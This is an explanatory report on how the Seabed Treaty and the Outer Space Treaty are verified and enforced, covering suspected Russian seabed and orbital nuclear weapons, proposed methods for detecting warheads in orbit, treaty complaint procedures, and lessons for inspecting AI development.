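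The ship's behaviour proves little by itself. RUSI's account of GUGI, which draws partly on classified Russian documents, describes crews that work as deep as 6,000 metres, tap cables, map the seabed and install sensors. One of their systems, Harmony, monitors the Arctic from the Murmansk area to Novaya Zemlya and Franz Josef Land. The treaty does not ban listening devices, so a crew lowering a heavy object from a crane in those waters could be doing lawful work.

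Other analysts have understood Skif differently. *Poseidon Torpedo*, on the submarine and naval technology website Covert Shores, links the name to rumours of a seabed version of Poseidon, a very large nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead. This version would wait on the bottom until needed. Covert Shores' *Pr.20183 Akademik Aleksandrov connected to Poseidon/Skif project* describes a tube-shaped object, probably a dummy for testing, aboard another Russian ship, but says that how the weapon would work is speculation. The *Sarov* was a test vessel for Poseidon, so its movements would fit either theory.

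The naval section of *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, an independent estimate of Russia's arsenal by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), includes no missile based on the seabed. It covers the Sineva, the newer Bulava and Poseidon, which Kristensen and colleagues did not believe was operational as of March. This is weak evidence that Russia has not deployed a seabed missile, because the estimate is based on official statements, press reports and commercial satellite images, and the images cannot show the seabed.

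The idea is at least partly workable. In the early 1960s the American company General Dynamics designed a capsule called Orca, which would sit on the seabed with a ballistic missile inside and rise to the surface to launch it when it received a sonar signal. Engineers successfully launched a quarter-scale version, as The Maritime Executive recounts, and expected each missile to cost about a tenth as much as one on a submarine. The US Navy chose submarines anyway. According to Euromaidan Press, the American military saw a problem in how to send data to missiles on the seabed, or check that they still worked, without revealing where they were. Helge Adrians, a German naval officer and visiting researcher at the institute SWP in Berlin, told the broadcasters that Russia might accept such difficulties to save on submarines and crews. He also mentioned the problems of currents, silt and power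 supply. If a missile needed regular maintenance, another navy could watch for the visits.

### What would make Skif a violation

Whether the treaty bans the suspected project depends mostly on its location. Fakti and Euromaidan Press both relay that it concerns Russian waters. In *Rusi žele nuklearne rakete na dnu mora* (Sulimanec, 2026), an interview for a Croatian newspaper on 29 May, Adrians spoke of containers lowered to the seabed in the Russian Arctic. The treaty permits them within 12 nautical miles of the Russian baseline, even with nuclear warheads. The baseline usually follows the shore at low tide, but it can cut across the mouth of a bay, so a container might be more than 12 miles from the nearest beach and still be legal. "The Russian Arctic" is too vague to show whether the containers are legal, because Russia's continental shelf extends far beyond the 12-mile limit.

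Beyond it, a nuclear-armed missile in a seabed silo would clearly be a violation. So would an empty silo designed for nuclear weapons, even one built only for tests. Russia might claim that a silo was for conventional missiles, but Leonard said in 1969 that a facility designed for nuclear weapons would still be banned even if it could also use conventional ones. The claim would be especially hard to believe if the launcher were built for a relative of the Sineva, a missile Russia uses to carry nuclear warheads.

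A test launch from a submarine would not count, nor would developing the missile on land. If Skif is a torpedo, the law is less clear. Leonard told the conference that a nuclear mine anchored to the bottom would break the treaty but that a submarine resting there would not, since it should be treated like any other ship. A Poseidon left on the seabed for months would move under its own power like a submarine but serve much the same purpose as a mine. Covert Shores takes the stricter view that deploying nuclear weapons on the seabed beyond 12 miles would break the treaty.

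The right to observe covers only part of this, because Article III(1) gives other parties no right to look in Russian territorial waters. There they have to rely on their own intelligence. They can evidently follow some of GUGI's work at sea. In September 2026 Britain, Norway and the United States tracked Russian submarines during secret weapon trials near Svalbard, according to a Reuters report relayed in BlackSeaNews' *РФ таємно випробовувала секретну зброю біля узбережжя Арктики*. The report was not about Skif, and there is no public record of any government raising Skif under the treaty.

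If the *Zvezdochka* lowered a container beyond the line, any party could follow it there and send down a camera. The pictures would show the container's location and size, and perhaps whether its lid could open for a missile. They would not show what was inside, and Russia could refuse to open the container as long as it admitted that the container was Russian.

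## Outer space, a ban without inspection

The Outer Space Treaty gives its parties fewer rights to check on one another than the Seabed Treaty does, and it never uses the word "verify". A government that suspects another of keeping a warhead in orbit can look for it with its own radars, telescopes and satellites, but it could do that without the treaty. No article requires a satellite's owner to show anyone what is inside.

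### Articles X to XII

Only Article XII provides for inspection. All stations, installations, equipment and vehicles on the Moon and other celestial bodies must be open to other parties' representatives "on a basis of reciprocity", according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*. Visitors must give reasonable notice so that the two sides can consult and the hosts can take safety precautions. American negotiators had wanted freer access, modelled on the Antarctic treaty. Soviet negotiators objected that this could be unsafe, as The Space Review's *Bombs in orbit?* recounts from American archives. The Americans gave way because they thought anyone who used safety as an excuse to keep visitors out would be easy to spot.

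A satellite in orbit is not on a celestial body, so Article XII does not cover it. So far the article has applied to little more than landers, rovers and equipment that astronauts left behind.

Articles X and XI are weaker. Under Article X, a state must consider requests from other parties to observe the flight of the objects it launches, but the governments have to agree on the terms, so the launching state can decline. An observer with permission could follow a rocket's path but would learn little about its cargo. Article XI commits the parties to inform the UN Secretary-General, the public and scientists about their activities in space "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable", and each government decides how much that is. Under Article VIII, a state keeps jurisdiction and control over any satellite on its registry, so a foreign astronaut who opened the casing would be tampering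 with another state's property.

### Why the United States gave up inspection

In 1960, President Eisenhower proposed a ban on nuclear weapons in space and insisted on "appropriate verification" through the United Nations. President Kennedy dropped that condition two years later. Porteous (2025), in *Modern arms control verification for the Outer Space Treaty*, reconstructs the decision from declassified papers.

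The American Academy of Arts and Sciences notes that Kennedy's administration wanted to avoid the political trouble that Soviet nuclear weapons passing overhead would cause. But a secret committee from the State and Defense Departments, the CIA and the new National Reconnaissance Office, which ran the spy satellites, unanimously advised against any ban. Its members thought that some inspection before launch might be feasible, but that the United States could not detect a nuclear weapon once it was in orbit. They also feared that foreign inspectors who came near American spacecraft might learn what the spy satellites could do. The government did not admit that the National Reconnaissance Office existed until 1992.

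In July 1962 Kennedy asked whether the United States had to insist on inspection "on all subjects", and told officials to find out what it could detect with its own equipment. In September 1963 a Soviet diplomat, Igor Usachev, told Raymond Garthoff of the State Department that Moscow had been "very wary" of inspection. Garthoff replied that the United States would not insist on it. He later described these talks in an article, *Banning the Bomb in Outer Space*.

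Soviet Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko proposed an agreement at the United Nations on 19 September, and the General Assembly unanimously adopted a resolution on 17 October. The Soviet government had agreed on condition that nobody would inspect payloads before launch and that the United States would rely on national technical means. According to the U.S. Department of State, the United States accepted these conditions because it judged its tracking systems good enough to detect launches and objects in orbit.

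The resolution was not legally binding, so a mistake about Soviet compliance seemed less serious than it would under a treaty. To monitor the 1963 test-ban treaty, the United States launched the Vela satellites to detect nuclear explosions. Instruments can detect the burst of radiation from a nuclear explosion in space from more than 100,000 kilometres away, but a stored warhead emits very little radiation.

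The question came up again in 1966, when the superpowers began turning the resolution into a treaty. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, America's most senior military officers, accepted the treaty but warned that the country could not verify whether there were weapons of mass destruction in orbit. According to a memo written in February 1967 to prepare for questions from Congress, the United States could easily detect satellites in low orbits and had "very high confidence" of detecting launches, but it might be unable to identify a disguised weapon.

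Even so, the administration did not ask for inspection, and it told its negotiators to abandon the talks if access to satellites became a requirement. It had a lot to hide, since by Huber's count 48 of the 121 launches attempted in the year before the treaty opened for signature carried a reconnaissance satellite.

Officials accepted the gap because, as a December 1966 memo put it, "A single weapon in space would not upset the [strategic] balance." A useful orbital force would need many weapons and a large supporting organisation, which would be extremely hard to conceal. Officials acknowledged in another memo that a few weapons might go undetected. They therefore judged verification by whether they would notice a dangerous number of weapons in time to respond, which is much easier than finding every one.

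They also expected to revisit the decision. In 1963 Secretary of State Dean Rusk wrote that unforeseen events might make "additional assurance" desirable. One of Kennedy's advisers thought that 100 to 500 objects in orbit would be a reason to worry. According to Huber, 16,946 payloads are now in orbit.

### Interceptors and an inspector that never flew

The United States meanwhile prepared to destroy a Soviet orbital weapon if one appeared. Program 505 used modified Nike Zeus missiles, which could reach satellites up to 200 nautical miles (370 kilometres) high and needed five hours to respond. Program 437 used Thor missiles and needed 36 hours of tracking data before launch. Both carried nuclear warheads, so shooting down one suspicious satellite could have damaged many others. Starfish Prime, an American test in July 1962, exploded a 1.4-megaton warhead 400 kilometres above the Pacific and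 damaged at least eight of the 24 satellites that were in orbit or were launched in the following weeks.

The Air Force developed Program 437 both as an interceptor, as Porteous describes it, and as a system for inspecting satellites visually, as The Space Review describes it. The inspection version carried a camera in place of the warhead. It was available by 1965, but its abilities were limited and the Air Force soon cancelled it.

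Program 922 came closest to providing a way to verify the ban. Its non-nuclear interceptors would have examined satellites at close range, and planners considered fitting them with detectors for nuclear material. The programme lost its funding as the Vietnam War changed budget priorities, and it never flew a test. Officials also considered sending astronauts to inspect satellites. NASA's Gemini crews had already shown they could meet another satellite in orbit, but NASA warned that a suspicious satellite might contain booby traps.

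The treaty did not mention inspecting satellites, so American lawyers argued that it did not forbid inspection. According to one memo, observing a satellite from close by was not harmful interference, and a bomb in orbit was not protected from inspection because it was not a peaceful activity. But an inspector could use the second argument only if they already knew that the satellite held a bomb. Under a later legal opinion, a state needed only strong reason to believe this, and could then invoke self-defence. The Soviet Union could have made the same argument about American spy satellites.

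### The 1967 ruling on the Soviet orbital weapon

The first dispute over compliance came within a month of the treaty's entry into force. On 3 November 1967, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara announced that the Soviet Union had tested a fractional orbital bombardment system. A modified R-36 missile would send a warhead of two to three megatons into a low orbit over the southern hemisphere, and a small rocket would then slow the warhead so that it fell on its target before completing one orbit. It would approach the United States from the south, where the country had little early-warning radar.

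McNamara said the tests did not break the treaty because they had carried no warhead, the test vehicle had come down before completing an orbit, and the treaty did not ban developing a weapon. Tracking data could support the claim about the orbit. The claim about the warhead was presumably an inference, given what officials had admitted nine months earlier about identifying a disguised weapon.

Some members of Congress were angry. State Department officials objected internally that nothing in the treaty limited the ban to full orbits, but the administration overruled them. The State Department then went further than McNamara and held that even a test with a nuclear weapon aboard would not violate the treaty, because the treaty was meant to stop states from keeping weapons in orbit more permanently. In June, it had applied the same idea to an American plan, concluding that nuclear anti-missile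 weapons stationed in orbit would break the treaty.

The Space Review attributes the ruling less to the treaty's wording than to the administration's need for Soviet help in completing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States had detected the tests, so the weak point was its reluctance to accuse the Soviet Union of a violation. The precedent seems to have lasted. In 2018, President Putin presented a successor to the R-36 with a video that showed it attacking by a similar route, and the State Department accused Russia of breaking another treaty but not the Outer Space Treaty.

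### Cosmos 2553 and the veto of 2024

In February 2024, Mike Turner, chair of the intelligence committee in the US House of Representatives, warned publicly of a "serious national security threat". News outlets then reported that American officials believed Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites from orbit. In May, Mallory Stewart of the State Department called the information credible, but said that Russia had not deployed the weapon.

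Russia launched the satellite Cosmos 2553 on 5 February 2022 into an orbit about 2,000 kilometres high, where it passes through a belt of natural radiation that most satellites avoid. The Russian defence ministry called it a technological spacecraft for testing instruments under radiation. American officials replied that the radiation there was too weak for the accelerated testing Russia described, according to Live Science's *US military confirms weapons in orbit* (2026). They believed Russia was using the satellite to test components for a nuclear weapon.

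Bart Hendrickx, who tracks Russian satellites, agreed that the official explanation was probably a cover story, but thought it hid a different purpose. He pointed out that the manufacturer's only other imaging satellites since 2000 had used radar, and that Cosmos 2553 repeated its path over the ground to within about a kilometre every four days, which is ideal for radar mapping. The Outer Space Institute's *Handle with Care* (2026) describes this argument and adds that by April 2025 the satellite seemed to be tumbling out of control. Both sides relied on the orbit, the manufacturer and Russia's own statements because nobody outside Russia had examined the payload.

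Even if the American account is right, Cosmos 2553 may be legal. A satellite that tests a weapon's electronics does not carry a nuclear weapon, and McNamara ruled in 1967 that the treaty allows development.

In 2024 Russia vetoed a UN Security Council resolution reaffirming that parties to the Outer Space Treaty must not place nuclear weapons in orbit, and China abstained. The veto is a reason for suspicion, but it does not show what Russia has built, and the treaty's ban remains binding.

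### Sputnik-S

The allegations became more specific in late 2026. In October the US Defense Intelligence Agency reported that Russia was developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon (David, 2026, *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds*). On 23 November the German broadcasters WDR and NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that Western intelligence services knew of a finished satellite, Sputnik-S, with a nuclear warhead, which Russia had kept near Moscow for several years. The services had warned in early November that Russia could launch it within 60 days, or by early January 2027.

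It is unclear how firmly Western intelligence services expect a launch. Lewis (2026), in *Russia May launch Sputnik-S in December*, notes that the German reports did not preserve the wording of the original warnings, so readers cannot tell whether the warnings meant "could" or "probably will". Cole's *What Happens if Russia Detonates a Nuclear Weapon In Space?* reports that Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear weapons, saw no evidence that Russia was putting anything nuclear in orbit. The Outer Space Institute had earlier suggested that Russia might have a development project with no plan to use it, or might be trying to unsettle NATO. Meduza's *Western intelligence services say Russia could put satellite with nuclear warhead* (2026) reports that the Russian embassy in Berlin rejected the accusations as propaganda.

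If the reports are accurate, Russia has not yet broken the treaty, because the ban applies to orbit and the satellite is still in a warehouse. Other governments have no right to inspect the warehouse, and American intelligence believes there would be virtually no effective way to counter the satellite once it was in orbit. Other governments can still make their suspicions public. *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear armed satellite?* (Cook, 2026) reports that William Alberque, a former head of NATO's non-proliferation centre, thought a German general's warning in June was an attempt to "dissuade Russia through exposure". If Russia never launches the satellite, Sputnik-S, outsiders will not know whether exposure worked or Russia never meant to launch it.

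The same lack of inspection makes it hard for the United States to reassure other governments. On 14 September 2026, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink confirmed for the first time that the country has weapons in orbit, but he did not describe them. The treaty allows conventional weapons in orbit, and there is no indication that these are nuclear, but no other government can check whether they are.

### Finding a warhead with natural radiation

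The uranium and plutonium in a warhead emit so few neutrons and gamma rays that they are hard to detect from a distance against the natural radiation of space. According to Physics World's *Satellite based sensor system designed to detect nuclear weapons in space*, an early proposal in Porteous's undergraduate thesis at Stanford was to measure radioactivity close to a suspicious satellite. Danagoulian found a way to use the natural radiation in the test.

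The Earth's magnetic field traps fast protons in a belt, and Cosmos 2553 flies through it. When one of these protons hits a heavy atom such as uranium, it knocks out a shower of neutrons. For a thick piece of uranium, the number is roughly:

neutrons per proton ≈ 50 × (*E* − 0.12)

*E* is the proton's energy in gigaelectronvolts (GeV), and the formula applies above 0.2 GeV. A proton of 1 GeV therefore releases about 44 neutrons. Aluminium and plastic, which make up most of an ordinary satellite, release very few. A thermonuclear warhead probably has a uranium casing and weighs more than 100 kilograms. Danagoulian estimates that it would emit about 91 billion neutrons every six hours in this orbit.

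The neutrons spread out in all directions, so few of them reach an inspecting satellite:

expected count = neutrons emitted × detector area ÷ (4π × distance²) × share registered

Danagoulian's detector is 30 centimetres square. At a distance of four kilometres, about 1,200 neutrons would reach it in 7.2 days, and it would register about one in 240 of them, or five on average. The estimate of about a week is based on this average, which leaves a chance of *e*⁻⁵, or less than 1 per cent, of registering none. The number of neutrons reaching the detector falls with the square of the distance, so an inspector one kilometre away would collect 16 times as many in the same time.

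Five neutrons are enough only if almost nothing else can produce a count. Hundreds of thousands of protons and electrons cross each square centimetre of the detector every second. Thin diamond sensors around each element would register these charged particles but let most neutrons pass, so the electronics could discard any signal that came with a hit on the diamond. Cosmic rays striking the atmosphere also produce neutrons, which arrive from below. The inspector would therefore take its readings from underneath the suspect, and compare a neutron's positions in two layers of detector to work out which way it came from. In a simulation of 1.68 billion neutrons from the atmosphere, none passed this test, which puts the false-alarm rate below 1.1 per cent for a week's observation.

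That figure accounts for natural background but not for innocent satellites with unusual contents. Lead and tungsten also release neutrons when protons hit them, so a satellite carrying a large block of either might look like it held a bomb. A satellite with a nuclear reactor might too, because the reactor contains uranium. The Soviet Union launched 35 reactor-powered radar satellites between 1967 and 1988, all legal. A positive reading would justify a closer look, but not an accusation without more evidence.

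A state could also hide a warhead behind plastic. Danagoulian estimates that 20 centimetres of polyethylene would let through only 3.4 per cent of the neutrons, and that an inspector at the same distance would then need a detector about 1.6 by 1.7 metres to finish in a week. The plastic would also trap the warhead's heat, about ten watts, which might make the warhead less reliable after years in orbit. A larger limitation is that the method works only in the proton belt, and most satellites fly below it.

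### Finding a warhead with a beam

Huber proposes that inspectors use their own radiation source. A laser would accelerate electrons to nearly 1 GeV over about ten centimetres, and a second laser pulse would bounce off them and become a narrow beam of photons, similar to X-rays but far more energetic. Such photons split uranium and plutonium nuclei, which then release neutrons.

These neutrons reach the detector later than the photons reflected from the beam. If the target is a kilometre away, the photons return within about seven millionths of a second of firing, while a typical neutron takes about 50 millionths to travel back. The detector can switch off during the flash and then start counting. A real warhead would also send back slow neutrons, because the high explosive around its core slows them down. An ordinary satellite would produce almost no slow neutrons.

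A second check can distinguish a warhead from harmless uranium. In a warhead, one splitting nucleus can set off others, so gamma rays keep coming for about a thousandth of a second. Gamma rays from a ball of depleted uranium, which a designer might use as ballast, stop after about a hundredth of that time. The inspector would have to be within about 550 metres to detect this difference at the normal dose, so Huber reserves the check for satellites that fail the first test.

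| Method | Distance | Observation time |
|---|---|---|
| Danagoulian, one inspector | 4 km | About a week |
| Danagoulian, ten inspectors | 4 km | 15 hours |
| Danagoulian, ten inspectors | 1 km | About an hour |
| Huber, flying alongside | Up to 1.8 km | About 6 minutes |
| Huber, flying past | Up to 0.7 or 2.9 km, depending on the beam | Less than a second |

Huber's inspectors would detect a warhead 90 per cent of the time and give a false alarm once in a thousand inspections. The beam would add less than 1 per cent to the radiation a satellite normally receives in five years. Both proposals still exist only as calculations and simulations. Several laboratories have demonstrated the main parts of Huber's electron source separately, but nobody has built a suitable laser that can work in space.

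To examine all 7,852 Starlink satellites in five years, Huber would need 69 inspectors that fly alongside their targets, or 20 if four of them carried the most powerful beam and flew past. Checking a random tenth would take about 17, or perhaps only two with a different design. If inspectors check a fraction *f* of the satellites and recognise a warhead with probability *κ*, their chance of finding at least one of *D* warheads is about:

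1 − (1 − *κf*)ᴰ

With *f* = 0.1 and *κ* = 0.9, they would have a 9 per cent chance of catching a state that had hidden one warhead, a 37 per cent chance if it had hidden five, and a 99 per cent chance if it had hidden fifty. Sampling would therefore suit the American officials of 1966, who worried about a large force, better than anyone worried about Sputnik-S. A single warhead now threatens far more than it did in 1966, because one explosion could disable thousands of satellites.

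### What inspectors would need from the law

States already fly satellites close to each other's without asking permission. A Russian satellite passed within four kilometres of an American commercial one in 2022, and American satellites came within ten kilometres of five Russian ones between 2016 and 2018. None of these approaches caused a serious crisis, so Danagoulian treats four kilometres as acceptable. But staying beside a secret military satellite for a week is more provocative than passing it. Thomas González Roberts of the Georgia Institute of Technology told Live Science that operators already get "really freaked out" when another satellite lingers.

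The owner could also move. Huber considers it trivial for a satellite to avoid an inspector that tries to stay alongside it, and therefore assumes an agreement with at least five parts:

- an annual quota of inspections, with rules for choosing targets, advance notice and a duty to hold the satellite's orbit
- rules on how close an inspector may come, based on the real risk of collision
- a procedure for managing each approach as it happens and for calling it off
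- limits on the radiation the target may receive
- rules for a second inspection after a suspicious reading

Few experts expect states to negotiate this soon. At a meeting in Geneva in May 2026, most participants thought reopening the treaty was politically unrealistic, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *Verifying the Prohibition on the Placement of Nuclear Weapons in Outer Space* (2026). They discussed adding a verification protocol, agreeing on how to interpret the existing text, and letting custom develop as states declared their own satellites and inspected those of others. Some found the last option the most promising because states could begin without a new treaty. Several thought that a gamma-ray detector could work without the satellite owner's cooperation, since it sends nothing at the satellite. Some also doubted that a US-run inspection would persuade rivals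 of the United States, and suggested sharing the technology or data with neutral states.

Porteous would ask states to give notice before launching nuclear power sources, so that legal reactors do not cause false alarms. Porteous also suggests equipment that would check for a warhead without revealing the rest of the payload. This would address the fear of exposing spy satellites, which shaped the 1962 decision.

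Inspectors could avoid most of the difficulties of distance and evasion by examining satellites before launch. The Soviet Union refused this measure in 1963, and the United States had its own reasons for avoiding it. Secrecy may be less of an obstacle now, because reconnaissance satellites account for about 5 per cent of launches, down from 40 per cent in the year before the treaty opened for signature. But to examine Sputnik-S, inspectors would need Russia to let them into a military store near Moscow and show them a satellite that breaks no rule while it stays on the ground.

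## Consultation, complaint and referral

A government that suspects a violation can say so publicly, as Western officials have done with Russia's satellites, or use any complaint procedure in the treaty. The Seabed Treaty sets out a series of steps, the last of which is referral to the United Nations Security Council. The Outer Space Treaty has only one relevant clause, which was written to address a different problem.

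### From a doubt to the Security Council

Article III of the Seabed Treaty, in the text that NTI reproduces, begins with observation. If "reasonable doubts" remain afterwards, the doubting state and the state responsible for the activity "shall consult with a view to removing the doubts". A government that refused to talk would therefore break the treaty, whatever it had on the seabed. But the article sets no date for the talks and doesn't say what the suspected state must bring to them, so that state can comply by attending and denying the allegation.

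If the doubts persist, the accuser must notify all the other parties. The states concerned must then cooperate on "such further procedures for verification as may be agreed", which can include an inspection. Because the procedures must be agreed, the suspect can stop the process by objecting to every proposed inspection, while attending every meeting and saying that it is cooperating. States in the region and any other party that asks may join the talks, so they could see the suspect doing this.

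Next, the accuser writes a report to all parties. The duty to circulate it begins only when the further procedures are complete, so a suspect that blocks those procedures also prevents the official report. The accuser can still publish its own account.

If a "serious question" remains, a party may refer the matter to the Security Council. A resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from the five permanent members. In 1971 the states best able to put a nuclear missile on the ocean floor were permanent members, so a complaint against one of them would probably have failed. Russia could likewise veto any resolution about Skif.

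After that, the accuser's only remaining option under the treaty is to leave it. Article VIII requires the country to give three months' notice to the other parties and the Security Council, including a statement of the "extraordinary events" that have put its supreme interests at risk. If the Council had blocked the country's complaint, the country could therefore present it to the Council again as a reason for withdrawal.

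In a working paper of 9 September 1969, Brazil argued that the treaty would be incomplete without a way to settle such disputes, and that many states would accept checks more readily if it had one. The negotiators left it out. The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea has a binding system for settling disputes, but states may exempt their military activities from it, and that exemption would probably cover a missile silo.

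### Harmful interference in space

The nearest equivalent in the Outer Space Treaty is Article IX, which concerns "potentially harmful interference" with other states' peaceful activities in space. A state that expects its plans to cause such interference must consult other states before going ahead. A state that fears interference from another state's plans "may request consultation", but the article does not oblige that other state to agree.

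This fits a hidden warhead badly, because a bomb inside a satellite interferes with nobody until it explodes. A complaint would therefore have to treat the launch as part of a plan to cause harm. But the article also covers activities a state is still planning, so another government could at least try to invoke it over Sputnik-S before the satellite is launched.

There is no public record of any state formally requesting consultation under Article IX. In January 2007 China destroyed one of its own weather satellites with a missile without consulting anyone, scattering thousands of fragments through busy orbits. The governments that objected used ordinary diplomatic protests. In December 2021 China complained to the UN that Starlink satellites had come dangerously close to its space station, but it cited Article V, which concerns dangers to astronauts.

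The Outer Space Treaty does not mention the Security Council. Any UN member can still bring a threat to peace before the Council, but if the suspected state is a permanent member, it is likely to veto a resolution on the matter, as Russia did in 2024.

### Cuba's complaint in 1997

Neither treaty's clause has a public record of use, so the best evidence comes from the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The convention has no inspections, but its parties promise to consult one another about any problem (Article V) and may complain to the Security Council about a breach (Article VI). *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Chalmers and Wingo, 2024), the London research centre VERTIC's study of consultation clauses, found that the parties had held only two formal consultative meetings. Britain and the United States raised the Soviet biological programme privately instead.

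The first meeting concerned an outbreak of *Thrips palmi*, a tiny insect that damages crops, which Cuba detected in December 1996. Cuba said the insect had never been found there before. A few months earlier, a Cuban airline pilot had reported seeing an American aircraft release a substance over the island. Cuba argued that, judging by the size of the population, the insects had arrived at about the time of the flight, and that the aircraft had crop-spraying equipment.

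Cuba requested a meeting in June 1997, and 81 parties attended in Geneva that August. The United States replied that its pilot had released smoke to alert the Cuban aircraft. It produced the flight manifest and the aircraft's specifications to show that the spray tanks would have been full of fuel, and suggested that winds from the Bahamas or travellers could have brought the insects. The parties had a month to comment. Few analysed the technical evidence, and only North Korea concluded that the United States had broken the convention.

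A panel with a British chairman and members from six other countries reported that it could reach no "definitive conclusion", because the subject was technically complex and too much time had passed. The meeting ended the dispute without clearing the United States or finding it guilty, and Cuba did not pursue the complaint further. Chalmers and Wingo suspect that the complaint was partly a political gesture. If so, a public hearing may have been most of what Cuba wanted.

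### Russia's complaint in 2022

In June 2022, four months after invading Ukraine, Russia requested the second meeting. It objected mainly to American military funding for Ukrainian biological laboratories. It also questioned the number of cholera and anthrax strains at one institute, research on diseases carried by birds and bats, and an American patent for a drone that would release mosquitoes. Representatives of 89 parties heard the case in August and September.

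Russia submitted 184 pages of scanned documents and 23 working papers, 13 of which were versions of its original questions. The United States complained that documents it had received earlier were too blurred to read. The United States and Ukraine responded on every area of concern, though not to every question, and brought in scientists and lawyers to explain the projects. The meeting reached no consensus. Russia and seven other states, including China, then declared that the questions remained unresolved. The American delegation said this statement had been circulating before the meeting began.

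Russia next asked the Security Council to investigate. On 2 November 2022 Russia and China voted for its resolution, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the ten other members abstained. The resolution needed nine votes and received two, so it would have failed even if no member had a veto. The vote showed that Russia's evidence had persuaded almost no other member to authorise an investigation, but it did not establish what the laboratories had been doing. Russia repeated the accusations at later meetings, and in December 2023 the United States declared the consultation "completed and closed".

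In both cases the parties agreed that everyone had followed the procedure but disagreed about the facts. Nobody had independent measurements to test the claims against, and in Cuba's case the hearing came eight months after the outbreak. A clause like this gives honest and dishonest accusers the same hearing.

These two meetings may make consultation look less effective than it is, because states tend to go public only after private talks have failed. Britain told the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2003 that it had raised doubts informally with several governments. Some of them invited British officials to visit a site, and others corrected their declarations. This worked partly because those governments had made declarations that Britain could question. Neither the Seabed Treaty nor the Biological Weapons Convention requires such declarations.

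### Who inspects, and who dares to ask

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari used a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre to examine 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. Their analysis, *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, came out of a research event in April 2026. In bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other 95 per cent of the time. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, for example, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

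Multilateral treaties used inspectors from an international institution 47.4 per cent of the time, compared with 4.9 per cent for bilateral treaties. Mutual visits are harder to organise among a hundred countries than between two, and a suspected country finds it harder to dismiss a neutral inspector as an enemy. Institutions also used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight or nine times as often as states that inspected each other.

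By contrast, all seventeen clauses in the database that protect national technical means (satellites and similar monitoring tools) are in bilateral treaties. In ten of them, states promise not to interfere with each other's tools, and the other seven forbid deliberate concealment. An AI agreement between the United States and China could therefore copy existing language, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues think that protecting such monitoring in a multilateral AI treaty would be new. A ban on concealment would be especially useful for AI, because a state that disguised a data centre would be in breach even before anyone knew what its chips were doing.

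Andersson Sundén and colleagues also write that states have historically not called for challenge inspections when a great power backs the violator. This is plausible, since an accuser risks a quarrel with the backer as well as the suspect. But they make the claim in their recommendations and give no figures to support it. The record of the Chemical Weapons Convention can't show whether a great power's backing makes a difference, because no party requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

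Syria's case suggests that a patron's protection has limits. Russia supported the Syrian government, but after inspectors found reasonable grounds to believe that Syria had used chemical weapons in 2017, the Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) ordered it to declare its stocks properly. When Syria did not, the member states suspended some of its rights in 2021, which they could do because Russia has no veto in the OPCW.

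### Inspections that nobody has to request

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a system in which inspections would not require an accuser. A new organisation would continuously collect data on electricity supply, chip exports and the use of cloud computing, along with readings that operators volunteered. An unexplained anomaly in a facility's computing would automatically trigger an inspection.

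Suppose an operator reports that 10,000 H100s are idle, but the grid is delivering about 14 megawatts to the building, roughly what those chips and their cooling would use at full load. Under an ordinary challenge procedure, some government would have to notice the mismatch and decide that an accusation was worth the damage to diplomatic relations. An automatic rule would require an inspection whenever such a mismatch occurred. States would have the political argument earlier, when they chose the rule, and they might be more reasonable then because none of them would know who would be inspected first.

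The proposal solves the accuser's problem, but the host government still has to let inspectors in, so the treaty would need to make refusal itself a violation. The data also come largely from the suspected country, which could stop reporting or falsify its grid records. A missing report could count as an anomaly, but a convincing false one would not. A covert project with its own generators and smuggled chips might leave no anomaly in the monitored data.

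Innocent events, such as a new customer, a cooling fault or a software update, can also change how a data centre uses power, so the threshold would have to balance missed violations against false alarms. Publishing the threshold would help a cheat stay just below it, but keeping it secret would make it look arbitrary to the states it applied to. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI to change so much every 6 to 24 months that inspection rules would need continual revision, and each revision would reopen the political argument.

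When a party demands a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it within 12 hours. By contrast, an inspection under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs 30 votes from a council of 51. The chemical weapons rule makes it hard for a suspected state's allies to block an inspection, but a party must still request one. An AI treaty could use the chemical weapons rule for requests from states and reserve automatic inspections for clear discrepancies at declared facilities, where inspectors would have the best data.

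### The American and Chinese channel

The United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced AI, have so far agreed only to talk. Their officials first met on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the American administration changed. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a briefing from mid-2026, attributes this mainly to the delegations, which were made up of general diplomats and security officials with neither technical knowledge of advanced models nor authority over them.

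Talks resumed in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Later that month, during Xi's state visit to the United States, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs covered both in three sentences of *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The White House announced the same arrangements using its preferred name for AI, "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

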